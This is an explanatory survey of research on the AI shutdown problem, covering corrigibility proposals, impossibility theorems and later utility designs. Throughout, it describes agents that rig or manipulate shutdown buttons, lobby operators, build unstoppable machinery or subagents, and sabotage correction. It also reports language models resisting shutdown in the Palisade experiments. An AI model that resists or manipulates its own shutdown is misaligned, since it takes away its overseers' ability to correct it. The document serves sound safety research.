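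Taylor's die offers a partial answer. With the die, U is an ordinary function of real events, so an agent that maximizes U has the usual reason to build successors that maximize it too. But the agent must have no influence over the die. If each intervention has a probability of one in a million and q is 0.9, a plan with U_N = 100 and U_S = 0 scores 0.00009. The agent could raise this to 90 by rigging the die so that the mechanism always holds the button up. Building the do operator directly into the agent's reasoning avoids the need for a die, but a commenter on *A shutdown problem proposal* considers it a central difficulty to keep an agent from overriding its hard-coded false beliefs.

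### Two subagents with a veto

Wentworth and Lorell's proposal replaces the weighted sum with a negotiation. Their AI contains two subagents, one that maximizes U_N under do(no press) and one that maximizes U_S under do(press). Both must agree on each action; otherwise, the AI takes a default action such as doing nothing.

Each subagent acts as if it were certain of the button's state, so each is willing to promise the other full control in the case it treats as impossible. After a press, the U_S subagent takes over and shuts the AI down. If people could press the button at any of several times, Wentworth and Lorell add a subagent for each time.

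In the machinery case, suppose doing nothing scores 0 under both utility functions. The U_S subagent vetoes unstoppable machinery, which scores −1,000, but has no reason to veto stoppable machinery, which scores 0. The AI therefore builds the stoppable kind, no matter how much it could save by leaving out the halting routine. In the coin case, neither subagent gains from the arm, because each reasons as if the arm could not move the button.

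This result depends on stoppable machinery being no worse than the default under U_S. If the machinery has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to stop, its expected U_S is −10, so the U_S subagent vetoes it and the AI does nothing. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that, when the default is to do nothing, the AI will act only if U_S can score higher some other way. They also leave open how to divide bargaining power. One commenter doubts that designers can divide it at all, since either subagent could demand an equal share and threaten to veto everything else. According to a reply in the same thread, if the two subagents together behave like a single maximizer, its apparent probability of a press will mostly reflect their bargaining power. The designers would then face the same choice as with Taylor's weights.

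Wentworth and Lorell list other gaps. Their AI does not try to keep the button working or the operators alive, so it would not particularly avoid actions that killed the operators as a side effect. One subagent might also escape the negotiation and act independently. They are least confident in their claim that the AI will not manipulate the button, because bets with outsiders who hold ordinary beliefs might give it a reason to do so. A respondent suggests preventing losses on such bets by adding a third subagent that uses the real probabilities and tries only to make money on the AI's internal betting market, but does not know whether this would bring back an incentive to influence the button.

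## Can any agent meet all the desiderata at once?

No agent can meet all five desiderata on their strictest reading. The machinery case showed that exact maximization of U_N conflicts with D4, and a 2023 proof shows that D5 can also conflict with D2 and D3. Thornley proved related results about agents that need not maximize expected utility. All these proofs depend on conditions that a designer could reject, so they rule out some solutions but not all.

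### Weak indifference and sane pure bets

The 2023 proof comes from *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, which a LessWrong user called Audere posted in May of that year. It concerns an event to which the agent should be indifferent, such as a press of the shutdown button, and a utility function U that the agent should otherwise pursue. The proof combines two conditions:

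- Weak indifference: if action A has a higher expected U than action B given that the event happens, and also a higher expected U given that it does not, the agent prefers A to B.
- Sane pure bets: if A and B lead to the same chance of the event, and A has the higher expected U overall, the agent prefers A to B.

Weak indifference follows from one way of formalizing D2 and D3. An agent that violates it may choose action B over action A even though A is better whether or not the button is pressed. B's only advantage is a different chance of a press, so the agent is giving up utility to prevent or cause one. The sane pure bets condition follows from one way of formalizing D5. If two actions carry the same chance of a press, the button gives the agent no obvious reason to choose the one with the lower expected U_N.

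### The courier between Northland and Southland

Audere's example is a war between Northland and Southland, which exactly one of them will win. The agent can profit by betting on the winner, but it should be indifferent to who wins. To place a bet, it sends a courier to one of the two countries. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits, and a winning bet pays 1. He also tries to persuade that country's king to surrender, which leaves the country with only a 0.1 chance of winning.

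A commenter translates the example into shutdown terms. A Northland victory means that people don't press the shutdown button, and a Southland victory means that they do. Sending the courier to Northland corresponds to acting in a way that looks dangerous, which will probably lead people to press the button, and sending him to Southland corresponds to looking safe. A bet on Northland is long-term work, such as building factories, that is useful only if the agent keeps running. A bet on Southland is cautious work that people can interrupt without loss.

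In the names of the four actions, the first letter gives the courier's destination and the second gives the bet.

| Action | Shutdown version | U if Northland wins (no press) | U if Southland wins (press) | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | Look dangerous, do long-term work | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NS | Look dangerous, do interruptible work | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
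| SS | Look safe, do interruptible work | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| SN | Look safe, do long-term work | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The two conditions together require four preferences:

1. The agent prefers NS to NN. Both give Northland a 0.1 chance of winning, and NS has an expected U of 0.8 against 0.1, so sane pure bets applies.
2. It prefers SS to NS. SS pays more if Northland wins (0 against −0.1) and more if Southland wins (1.0 against 0.9), so weak indifference applies.
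3. It prefers SN to SS. Both give Northland a 0.9 chance, and SN has an expected U of 0.8 against 0.1, so sane pure bets applies again.
4. It prefers NN to SN. NN pays more if Northland wins (1.0 against 0.9) and more if Southland wins (0 against −0.1), so weak indifference applies again.

The agent therefore prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN. These preferences form a cycle, so an agent with consistent preferences must lack at least one of them. The conflict arises because weak indifference has the agent compare payoffs case by case, regardless of how likely each case is, while sane pure bets requires it to consider the likelihoods. In the second step of the cycle, for example, the agent saves the fee of 0.1 but reduces its chance of winning the bet from 0.9 to 0.1.

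A better choice of U_N would not help. Audere argues that a similar problem exists for every utility function that assigns different values to at least two outcomes.

A simpler definition of indifference leads to the same result. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two actions that have the same expected U given a press and the same expected U without one, since such actions can differ only in the chance of a press. An action C with the payoffs of SS and the probabilities of NS would have an expected U of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This is higher than the 0.8 of NS at the same chance of a press, so sane pure bets ranks C above NS. By the simpler definition, the agent is indifferent between C and SS. It must therefore prefer SS to NS, as weak indifference requires, which makes its preferences circular again.

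### Which condition do the proposals break?

The 2015 agent violates sane pure bets. It ranks first actions by v_N, in the order NN, SN, SS, NS. This order agrees with three of the four steps and violates only the first, because the agent prefers NN to NS. In shutdown terms, the agent makes a press 90% likely, yet does only the work that pays off if nobody presses the button.

The agent breaks the same condition by accepting the paperclip bet at any odds. In Audere's version, the bet stays in a sealed container for 364 days, so it cannot affect what happens to the button.

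The dead-button agent (D5*) violates weak indifference instead. If the bets pay the same whether or not the agent is still running, it ranks the actions by their overall averages, so it prefers NS to SS even though SS yields 0.1 more whether or not the button is pressed. In shutdown terms, its work yields utility only after a press, so it gives up 0.1 to make a press likely, which violates D3. The base agent (D5) and Taylor's causally indifferent agent both accept losing bets, which violates sane pure bets.

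*Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* describes an agent that escapes the circle by having fewer options. Its designers list every action that counts as preventing or causing a press, and its utility function rules them out. If the list includes everything that affects the chance of a press, the remaining actions cannot form a circle. Such an agent would not send the courier at all.

The post also proves that every solution must depend on such a list. If designers added the agent's favourite action to the list of preventing actions, a correct utility function would have to make the agent choose something else. The post concedes that the proof is trivial, but the requirement is hard to meet because designers do not know the whole list in advance. They must also decide difficult cases, such as whether it counts as prevention if an agent alarms its operators but also breaks their legs,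 leaving the chance of a press unchanged.

### Should an agent make sane pure bets?

The commenter who translated the courier problem considers sane pure bets undesirable. An AI might use nanomedicine to raise human intelligence, with a U_N that values earlier gains more. It could conduct careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that raises intelligence quickly but also rewrites people's values so that they love the AI and never want to shut it down. If the chance of a press is close to zero either way, sane pure bets requires the AI to release the virus, because that yields more U_N.

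The condition fails here because it compares only the chances that the button is pressed, not how the agent produces those chances. The same gap allowed an agent to manipulate the programmers' choice of when to press the button, as long as they pressed it equally often. The virus example is a good reason not to apply sane pure bets to every pair of actions.

But the objection does not defeat the proof, which applies sane pure bets only to NN against NS and to SS against SN. Within each pair, the courier visits the same country and makes the same plea for peace, so the agent influences the war in the same way. A narrower condition covering only such pairs would still produce the circle. The commenter's remedy, a fixed-weight formula similar to Taylor's, violates sane pure bets even in some cases where the agent manipulates nobody.

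The proof shows that no consistent agent can meet both conditions in every situation. Audere does not conclude from this that the shutdown problem is unsolvable, because the proof does not rule out agents that break one condition in clear and limited ways, with known bounds on how much utility they lose.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley proves three theorems that do not assume a particular formula for U, or even that the agent has a utility function over lotteries. A lottery here assigns probabilities to possible histories, which are sequences of states and actions.

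The First Theorem concerns a situation in which the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions change only the chance of a press. They do not change what happens after a press or what happens without one. The theorem has six conditions:

1. Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what other options it has.
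2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step in each case, and uses these predictions to evaluate its present actions.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button.
4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: the agent does not care about shifts of probability between prospects that it ranks equally.
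5. Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X rather than Y to a lower one.

An agent that meets all six conditions will try to prevent the button press if it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause it if it prefers the outcome with one. Backward Induction treats each action as a mixture of the two outcomes, and Better Chances requires the agent to pick the mixture most likely to produce the one it prefers. The theorem does not apply if the agent has no preference between them.

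The Second Theorem shows that such a lack of preference is rare in agents that distinguish finely between outcomes. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which requires the agent to rank one of any two lotteries above the other or rank them equally. If an agent meets these three conditions and has no preference between X and Y, then every lottery it ranks above X also ranks above Y, and every lottery it ranks below X also ranks below Y.

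The agent in Thornley's example can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and it prefers more facts when runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a reason to influence how long it runs. The fixed shutdown reward in the 2015 paper had a similar limit, because one value of c could balance only one level of success without a button press.

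The First Theorem assumes that the agent can interfere with the button without giving up utility. The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes give up utility at an earlier step to prevent or cause a press at a later one. A patient agent is one that will accept less utility now in exchange for enough utility later. The theorem also requires Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and adds Pareto Indifference. An agent that satisfies Pareto Indifference is indifferent between histories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.

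Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second than 50 facts at the first and nothing at the second. Suppose it is also indifferent between running during the second step without discovering anything and being shut down during that step. By Transitivity, it prefers discovering nothing and then 101 facts to discovering 50 facts and then being shut down. It would therefore give up the 50 facts if this prevented shutdown at the second step. More patient agents would give up more, and Thornley argues that an agent with no patience would be of little use.

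Soares and colleagues showed when expected-utility maximizers have an incentive to interfere with the shutdown button. Thornley proved theorems about a wider class of agents, showing when that incentive leads to action and identifying two trade-offs. An agent that discriminates more finely has a preference in more situations about whether the button is pressed, and a more patient agent will give up more to act on that preference.

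One reader of the LessWrong version considered the Second Theorem well known and thought the Third added little to the observation that an agent willing to use resources now for later gains will also use them to affect its shutdown. Thornley replied that working through the details had led to the idea of using incomplete preferences. Another reader argued that nobody should want an agent to keep the chance of a button press constant, since a helpful agent naturally lowers it. An agent told to keep the chance constant might replace the people at the button with a random number generator. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that the First Theorem applies only where the agent can influence nothing except the chance of a press.

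### What the theorems leave open

Thornley presents the theorems as a guide for designers, who must find a condition that a useful agent can violate in a way that keeps it from interfering with the shutdown button. Dropping Backward Induction would produce an agent that cannot think even one step ahead. Dropping Better Chances would make the agent act senselessly under uncertainty. Making the agent impatient would limit what it would sacrifice to influence the button, but would also make it less useful.

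Training the agent to dislike interfering with the button would break the third condition. Thornley doubts that developers can currently verify that such training has worked, though he doesn't prove that it would fail. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers penalized, such as blocking access to the button, and later create a decoy button or mislead its operators. Its aversion might also be strong enough for every situation in training but too weak for an unusually valuable opportunity after deployment. Thornley prefers to give up Completeness.

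Armstrong's indifference method seems to avoid the theorems in a different way, but Thornley and a commenter disagree about how. Thornley argues that it violates Option Set Independence. Suppose an agent can either shut down or avoid shutdown and get a utility of 1. The correction makes these two options equal. If the agent had a third option, to avoid shutdown and get 2, the correction would rise, and shutting down would become better than the option worth 1. The commenter replies that the 2015 agent acts like a maximizer that believes nobody will press the button, and that such a maximizer satisfies Option Set Independence.

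The formula supports both descriptions. While the available second actions stay fixed, U is a single function and gives one ranking. If the agent gains a better second action for the case without a press, v_N rises, and so does f. Shutting down after a press then has a higher utility, although the shutdown itself hasn't changed.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that many people overestimate how much these results support the claim that AI threatens human existence. The paper considers only situations in which an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. In those situations, the agent should shut down on request and not try to prevent requests, while otherwise pursuing its goals competently. Thorstad drops the requirement that the agent not cause shutdown, because encouraging a shutdown request may be desirable when the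 alternative is catastrophe.

Thorstad discusses only the First Theorem and challenges only one of its six conditions, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. In Thorstad's model, people may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. Such a request can change the agent's behaviour in two ways. It may be evidence that continuing would be disastrous, which may lead the agent to prefer shutdown. An agent that respects human preferences may also dislike ignoring a request, even if it would interfere with the button when nobody had asked it to stop. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something it has found but drops it when told to.

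The evidence argument is consistent with the First Theorem, which implies that an agent that comes to prefer shutdown will try to cause it. The argument also depends on what the agent values. Suppose continuing is worth 20 if all goes well and −1,000 if it ends in catastrophe, while shutting down is worth 0. If the request raises the agent's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the expected value of continuing falls from about 19 to −31, so the agent prefers to stop. But the button is there because U_N may be flawed. If U_N also gives 20 to the outcome that people regard as catastrophic, continuing is still worth 20 after the request, so the agent prefers to continue.

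The argument from respect for requests rejects the third condition, and it could be extended to the Third Theorem. An agent that respects requests may violate Pareto Indifference, because it need not be indifferent between two histories with the same utilities and shutdown time if it disobeyed a request in only one of them. But its respect would have to be strong and general enough to outweigh its other goals, and Thornley doubts that training can give any assurance of this. Thorstad replies that developers need to train this particular aversion to disobedience only if agents would otherwise cause catastrophes and ignore emphatic warnings, and that Thornley has not shown that they would. The difficulty of fully aligning an agent does not show that it would be this indifferent to people.

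Thorstad's model does not cover agents that prevent the request. For example, the builder who stops answering the phone to avoid a cancellation never refuses an order to stop. In the model, the agent acts only after the request has either come or failed to come. An agent that could act earlier would have no request to respect and no new evidence of danger. Thorstad's second requirement rules out preventing requests, but the argument does not show why an agent would meet it.

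Thorstad makes a stronger case against a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023). They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that gives the best behaviour in the situations the agent has encountered. On that assumption, fewer of these reward functions favour shutdown in a new situation than favour states the agent can keep returning to. Thorstad objects that trained systems carry what they learn into new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

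Thorstad also considers the Palisade experiments, in which three language models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs while working through a list of problems. Telling them to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Nanda's team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to let the shutdown happen. Thorstad concludes that one task with little at stake is weak evidence about catastrophes. The results show that clear requests can change behaviour, as the dog analogy suggests, but the experiments did not test whether a model would prevent people from making the request.

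Thorstad shows that the First Theorem cannot establish the wider claim about existential risk without further assumptions about what agents value. The theorem still holds for agents that meet its six conditions.

### Accepting every correction

In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner (forum name TurnTrout) considers the broader demand that an agent accept whatever new behaviour people choose for it. "VNM" refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms characterize agents that maximize expected utility.

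The model has three places, A, B and C. The agent starts at B and gets a reward that depends on where it is after ten steps. At the first step, it can disable correction and then move freely. If it doesn't, people correct it and it must go to a place they have chosen. TurnTrout calls the agent weakly corrigible to a correction if at least one of its best plans allows that correction, and strictly corrigible if all of them do.

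Suppose the agent values ending at A at 3, at B at 2 and at C at 1, however it gets there. If people would send it to A, allowing correction and disabling correction are both worth 3, so the agent is weakly corrigible. If they would send it to C, it disables correction and goes to A. Strict corrigibility is impossible here, because an agent that disables correction can still go wherever people would have sent it. To be weakly corrigible to all three corrections, the agent must value all three places equally, so it has no goal.

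The reward could instead depend on whether people corrected the agent. If correction adds 10 to the value of every place, the agent gets at least 11 by accepting correction and at most 3 by disabling it, so it is strictly corrigible to all three corrections. But if people would normally leave the agent alone and it can manipulate them into correcting it, it will do so for the extra 10. A fixed shutdown reward produced the same failure when it was too high.

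The result rules out a fixed ranking of final outcomes that makes an agent strictly accept every correction and never seek one. It does not cover every decision process or every kind of utility function, which is why TurnTrout put the word "can" in the title. Commenters suggested utility functions that score the whole history, not just the final state. One commenter proposed compensating the agent at the moment of correction, as Holtman does, so that it has no incentive to resist or seek correction. TurnTrout replied that manipulating people would still tie for best, which does not fit the spirit of strict corrigibility.

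Another way to avoid the result is to use an objective that changes with the environment. TurnTrout's example is attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of goals, compared with doing nothing. If doing nothing would lead to immediate shutdown, preventing shutdown would change this ability greatly, so the agent would receive a large penalty. The method works only in a narrow range of situations, and TurnTrout does not consider it a solution. The result also does not apply to the 2015 proposal, because that proposal's correction term depends on the agent's predictions about its environment.

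In a note added in 2023, TurnTrout called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it treats reward as the agent's goal and assumes that the agent behaves optimally. In real training, reward mainly updates a network whose behaviour need not be optimal. This criticism applies less to Audere and Thornley, whose conditions concern an agent's preferences however it acquired them. Their theorems do not show whether training will produce agents with preferences as consistent as those conditions require.

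## Do later utility functions meet all five desiderata?

Three researchers have since designed utility maximizers that they say can meet all five desiderata. Each proves part of this claim and relies on assumptions for the rest. D4 is still the hardest to meet. In the machinery case, all three agents need an added rule to make them build machinery that can stop.

### A correction computed at the press

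Holtman published the earliest of these designs in 2019 and revised it in 2020. It scores the agent step by step instead of once at the end. Before the press, the agent collects rewards under R_N, a step-by-step version of U_N. Afterwards it collects them under R_S, a similar version of U_S. At the moment of the press, it also receives a one-off correction:

f = V_N − V_S

V_N is the total future reward that an agent with R_N could expect if it started acting in the current state of the world, with the button already pressed. V_S is the same total for an agent with R_S.

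The 2015 correction used an average over the cases without a press, and the agent could raise that average by arranging for a press after bad news. V_N already takes the bad news into account. If the arm presses the button after tails, V_N is 0, so the agent gains nothing by building the arm.

This is the calculation that *Improvement on MIRI's Corrigibility* later used for button inefficiency, so the agent follows D5*, the dead-button reading. Holtman proves that before the press it acts exactly as an R_N maximizer would, and that after the press it acts exactly as an R_S maximizer would, which is D1. The proofs require three conditions:

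1. The agent's best action never alters its reward function.
2. The rewards do not depend on which function the agent carries.
3. Nothing else in the world reacts to which function it carries.

In the car-factory simulation, the uncorrected agent lobbied to delay the button press whenever it had any power to do so. The corrected agent never lobbied, even when one lobbying step could have moved the button press by five steps. Holtman also simulated a version of the coin case. The agent could stake one step's output of 10 cars on a gamble that paid 20 cars or none. The gamble came with an arm that pressed the button if the agent lost.

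| Chance of winning | No correction | 2015 correction | Holtman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Refuses | Gambles | Refuses |
| 0.4 | Refuses | Gambles | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Refuses | Gambles | Indifferent |
| 0.6 | Refuses | Gambles | Gambles |
| 0.7 | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

The uncorrected agent refuses gambles with good odds because losing also causes the button to be pressed. The 2015 agent accepts any odds, and the agent with the new correction considers only the odds. Holtman still counts that agent's gambles as a failure of D3, because they can cause a button press. The example of the fly on the button suggests a less severe judgment, since when the probability of winning is above 0.5, the agent would take the same gamble even without an arm to press the button.

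The correction can make the agent waste resources, because the agent plans as if it will go on building petrol cars forever, even when it can predict the button press exactly. In one run, it gave up the whole output of the sixth step to double its petrol-car capacity, but the button press came before it could use the new capacity.

### Why the agent protects its shutdown code but not the machinery's

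The 2015 agent deletes its own shutdown routine if this frees a little memory. Holtman blames this partly on the 2015 model, which keeps the utility function outside the world, where nothing can change it. In the newer model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent has to predict how it would act if that function changed.

Suppose V_N is 100 and an intact agent would score 0 under R_S by shutting down. An agent with a damaged R_S would keep running after a press and score −1,000. The correction still subtracts what an intact agent would have scored, so the damaged agent's total after a press is −1,000 + 100 − 0 = −900, compared with 100 for the intact agent. As long as there is some chance of a press, the agent has a reason to keep R_S intact. This covers the part of D4 about successors.

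The agent protects its correction only up to a point. Holtman simulated a visitor that offered the agent free petrol cars for deleting the correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, then lobbied against the button press. In some runs it began lobbying before the visitor arrived, to prepare for life without the correction. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it took 5,006 cars to persuade the agent. But such a penalty can also make the agent devote too many resources to guarding itself against meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatens to tamper with it.

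This protection does not extend to machinery, because machinery is part of the world that V_N and V_S both start from. If the machinery cannot be stopped, even an intact R_S agent would lose 1,000 units after the shutdown button is pressed, so V_S is −1,000. The correction then cancels the loss, as it did in the 2015 proposal, and the agent builds unstoppable machinery to gain 1 unit.

### A minimum standard for shutdown

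Holtman fixes this with a second term, g. At every step before the button press, g subtracts 10,000 if an R_S agent taking over at that moment could expect less than a set minimum. The same term applies in the imagined future from which the agent computes V_N, so changing when the button is pressed would not help the agent avoid the penalty.

In the machinery case, suppose the minimum is −5. Unstoppable machinery falls below it and has a utility of 101 − 10,000 = −9,899, so the agent builds the stoppable kind, which has a utility of 100. The minimum also limits the inspections that worried Soares and colleagues. Machinery with a 1 in 100 chance of failing to stop has an expected U_S of −10, which is below the minimum. One inspection raises this to −1, which is above it, so the agent has no reason to make another.

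However, the agent ignores any harm that leaves U_S above the minimum. If unstoppable machinery would lower U_S by only 4, the agent would build it to save any amount. Designers must also choose the minimum on U_S's arbitrary scale. The agent now gives up some U_N before the button press, which Holtman treats as an allowed exception to D5.

The term g also helps meet a sixth desideratum, which Holtman added to the original five: the agent should maintain whatever sensors and equipment it needs to shut down properly. At the tenth step of one simulation, the factory would lose its ability to build electric cars unless the agent gave up one car to prevent this. The agent gave up the car when g was included, but without g it kept the car, and after the loss it could build nothing that R_S valued.

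Another simulation let the agent build a second petrol line run by a subagent. It could choose a subagent that obeyed stop signals or one that ignored them, and both cost the same. The agent with f alone was indifferent between them, and adding g made it choose the obedient one. Holtman also tried leaving out g and multiplying f by 0.9, which resembles the partial subtraction that Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested. That agent also chose the obedient subagent, but it spent two steps lobbying for the stop button to be pressed later.

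If the second line makes only engines, g no longer helps, because R_S counts only finished cars and so gives no penalty for an engine factory that never stops. Holtman expects advanced agents to keep control of their subagents anyway, since they may want to give them new tasks later. The claim to meet D4 depends on this expectation, which the paper does not prove. In the machinery case, an agent that saw no future use for control would save the unit. Holtman also suggests making stoppable components the cheapest on the market and writing better definitions of a subagent and of stopping.

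### Making the button expensive to touch

The proofs do not cover D2 and D3. The correction removes the agent's interest in the change from R_N to R_S, but R_N may give it other reasons to touch the button. In Holtman's simulations, the agent left the button alone if pressing or disabling it reduced that step's output by 1%, was indifferent if output stayed the same, and pressed or disabled it if output rose by 1%. The agent would therefore also damage the button for a small unrelated gain, such as 0.01 from the copper in its wiring.

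TurnTrout objected to compensation schemes of this kind because manipulation would still tie for best. Holtman proposes breaking the tie through engineering. In one arrangement, an operations centre regularly sends the agent a signed message permitting it to keep using R_N, and the agent treats a missing message as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to steal or crack the centre's key, which would take resources it could use to make cars. R_N can also penalize anything that enters a safety zone around the agent's hardware, although the agent may find loopholes in the zone's definition.

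Talking to people is often easier than cracking a key, and it can bring benefits unrelated to the change of reward function. Holtman notes that the agent in a 2020 companion paper provably meets all six desiderata but may still do some "lobbying for other reasons". In the warehouse example, for instance, a dead-button agent persuades people not to press the button so that they do not scrap the stock.

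The new correction still subtracts V_S, using the kind of minus sign that Arbital warned against. Holtman found that the agent can therefore gain by building a device that sabotages electric-car production if it detects R_S in the agent's hardware. The real agent never triggers the device because it carries the combined function, but the agent imagined in the calculation of V_S carries R_S alone and does trigger it. If V_S is really 40 and the device lowers the imagined value to 10, the agent's total after a press rises from V_N to V_N + 30.

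The simulated agent built this device and then lobbied for an earlier button press. Holtman found the problem while trying to complete the proof without the third condition. A revised correction, in which the imagined agents have the same combined function as the real one, removes the incentive and needs only a version of the first condition.

### Nayebi's five ranked utilities

Holtman's penalty of 10,000 works because it is much larger than anything the agent can gain from its task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses such differences in scale to build the whole utility function. It describes an off-switch game in which an assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The assistant can also send the person a message. Its utility function is a weighted sum of five utilities, with weights chosen so that the task reward counts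 least. The example weights below satisfy Nayebi's conditions when the task reward lies between −10 and 10 and the smallest impact that registers is 0.5.

| Utility | Possible values | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching off | 100 |
| Access to the switch | Down to −1 for changing the chance that the switch works | 70 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 60 |
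| Low impact | Down to −1 for changing how well a set of other goals could be pursued | 50 |
| Task reward | −10 to 10 | 1 |

The proof for one round compares the worst score from waiting with the best score from acting at once. An assistant that waits keeps the switch working, so it scores at least 100 − 60 − 50 − 10 = −20. An assistant that acts at once scores at most −100 + 60 + 10 = −30. Waiting therefore scores at least 10 points higher, whatever the task. Similar comparisons show that the best policy is to tell the truth and avoid any impact that registers. The assistant maximizes its task reward only once these conditions are met. Nayebi concludes that the assistant meets D1, D2, D3 and D5 in a single round.

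D5 holds only in a weak sense, because the assistant asks before everything it does. On either the base-agent or the dead-button reading, an agent would do the job without asking. The low-impact step also assumes that the assistant always has an option with no measurable impact, which would be rare on a building site.

D2 and D3 are also uncertain. After the first four utilities narrow its choices, the assistant picks the message with the highest expected task reward, given how the person is likely to respond. It can therefore select true statements that win approval. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can omit crucial information, and relies on the impact term to deal with this.

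In a workshop version published in February 2026, Nayebi adds an impact measure meant to penalize any change the assistant causes in the chance of a shutdown. But the formula uses the highest chance of shutdown that people or other outside forces could bring about. As long as somebody can reach the switch, that chance stays at 1, even if the assistant has talked everyone out of using it. Nayebi also penalizes changes to the assistant's own values, and claims a "complete formal solution" only for the off-switch game.

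An assistant that meets the desiderata can still do harm. If acting has a value of −2, shutting down has a value of −1, and the person approves everything, the assistant does harm every time. Nayebi proves that the expected value of the outcome is at least 0 if the person always refuses actions worse than shutdown and shutdown has an expected value of at least 0.

In the machinery case, scaled to fit the bound of 10, leaving out the halting routine gains about 0.1. If the missing routine counts as a change of 0.5 in the impact term, the assistant would lose 0.5 × 50 = 25 by leaving it out, so it builds stoppable machinery. This works only if the designers included a goal that the routine affects. For subagents, Nayebi requires any agent that the assistant creates to inherit the same five utilities. This secures D4 by limiting what the assistant can build, so the assistant doesn't need an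 incentive to obey the rule.

### Why a large bonus is not a ranking

Finite weights can put obedience first only if the possible gains from disobedience stay below a known limit. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyze the case where there is no such limit. In their model, a person tells a robot to shut down or stay on, and the robot obeys or disobeys while also helping with a task. They assume that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task do not depend on each other, so the robot's utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part.

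The shutdown part of the utility function must depend on the shutdown command. Otherwise the robot will block shutdown if it always prefers to stay on, or cause shutdown if it always prefers to stop. If it learns from examples that leave out the command, it will adopt whichever preference is more common in the data. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest that designers build in a bonus for obeying the command and have the robot learn only the value of the tasks.

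Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 50 for obeying a shutdown command and 10 for each completed task. It obeys if this means leaving four tasks undone, but with six tasks left it can earn 60 by disobeying, which is more than the bonus. Any finite bonus fails once there are enough tasks. With an infinite bonus, an obedient robot would have no reason to prefer good work to bad, because infinity plus 10 is no greater than infinity plus 5.

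Ordinary utilities are "Archimedean", which means that enough small gains always add up to more than any large one. Benavoli and colleagues replace the single utility number with an ordered pair. The robot compares options by obedience first and uses task performance only to break ties. No number of completed tasks can then outweigh a command, but the robot still prefers better work when its options are equally obedient.

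This escapes the problem of adding up tasks, but it raises the old question of how much an agent should give up to stay stoppable. If obedience always comes first, the agent must carry out every extra inspection that would make shutdown even slightly more reliable. Benavoli and colleagues see this difficulty in a rule against killing, which might forbid a robot to drive because every trip carries some risk. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and its effects are predictable. In the machinery case, though, the agent is uncertain how reliable shutdown is. In their model, the person also gives the command before the robot acts, so the result doesn't cover a robot that influences which command it receives.

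### What happens over many rounds

Nayebi keeps the weights finite over many rounds by discounting later rewards. The guarantee requires that the advantage of behaving safely now exceed everything the assistant could gain later by misbehaving. With the example weights, each round is worth between −290 and 290. At a discount factor of 0.9, which Holtman used in his simulations, each round counts 90% as much as the one before. The possible later gain is then 2 × 290 × 0.9/0.1 = 5,220, while the guaranteed advantage of waiting is only 10, so the requirement is not met.

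Larger weights do not solve this, because they also increase the later gains. According to Nayebi, the discount factor must be below 1/3, or lower still if the impact measure registers small changes. The ranking of the weights makes the limit stricter. The margin that protects low impact is at most the fourth weight, and the three weights above it are all larger, so one round can be worth more than four times the fourth weight. The condition can hold only if the discount factor is below 1/9.

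For higher discount factors, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards. But a cap that applied to every round would also reduce what the assistant gains by behaving safely now, so the guarantee would still require a discount factor below one half. In Thornley's terms, it covers only very impatient agents, which give so little weight to future results that they would struggle to finish long tasks such as building a house.

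Learned utilities add errors, but these matter little in a single round. With the example weights, the chance that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has a measurable impact is at most 0.32 times a combined error. This error is the utility lost through imperfect planning plus four times the largest mistake in the learned utility. If the planning loss and the largest mistake are both 0.1, the combined error is 0.5 and the chance of failure is at most 16%.

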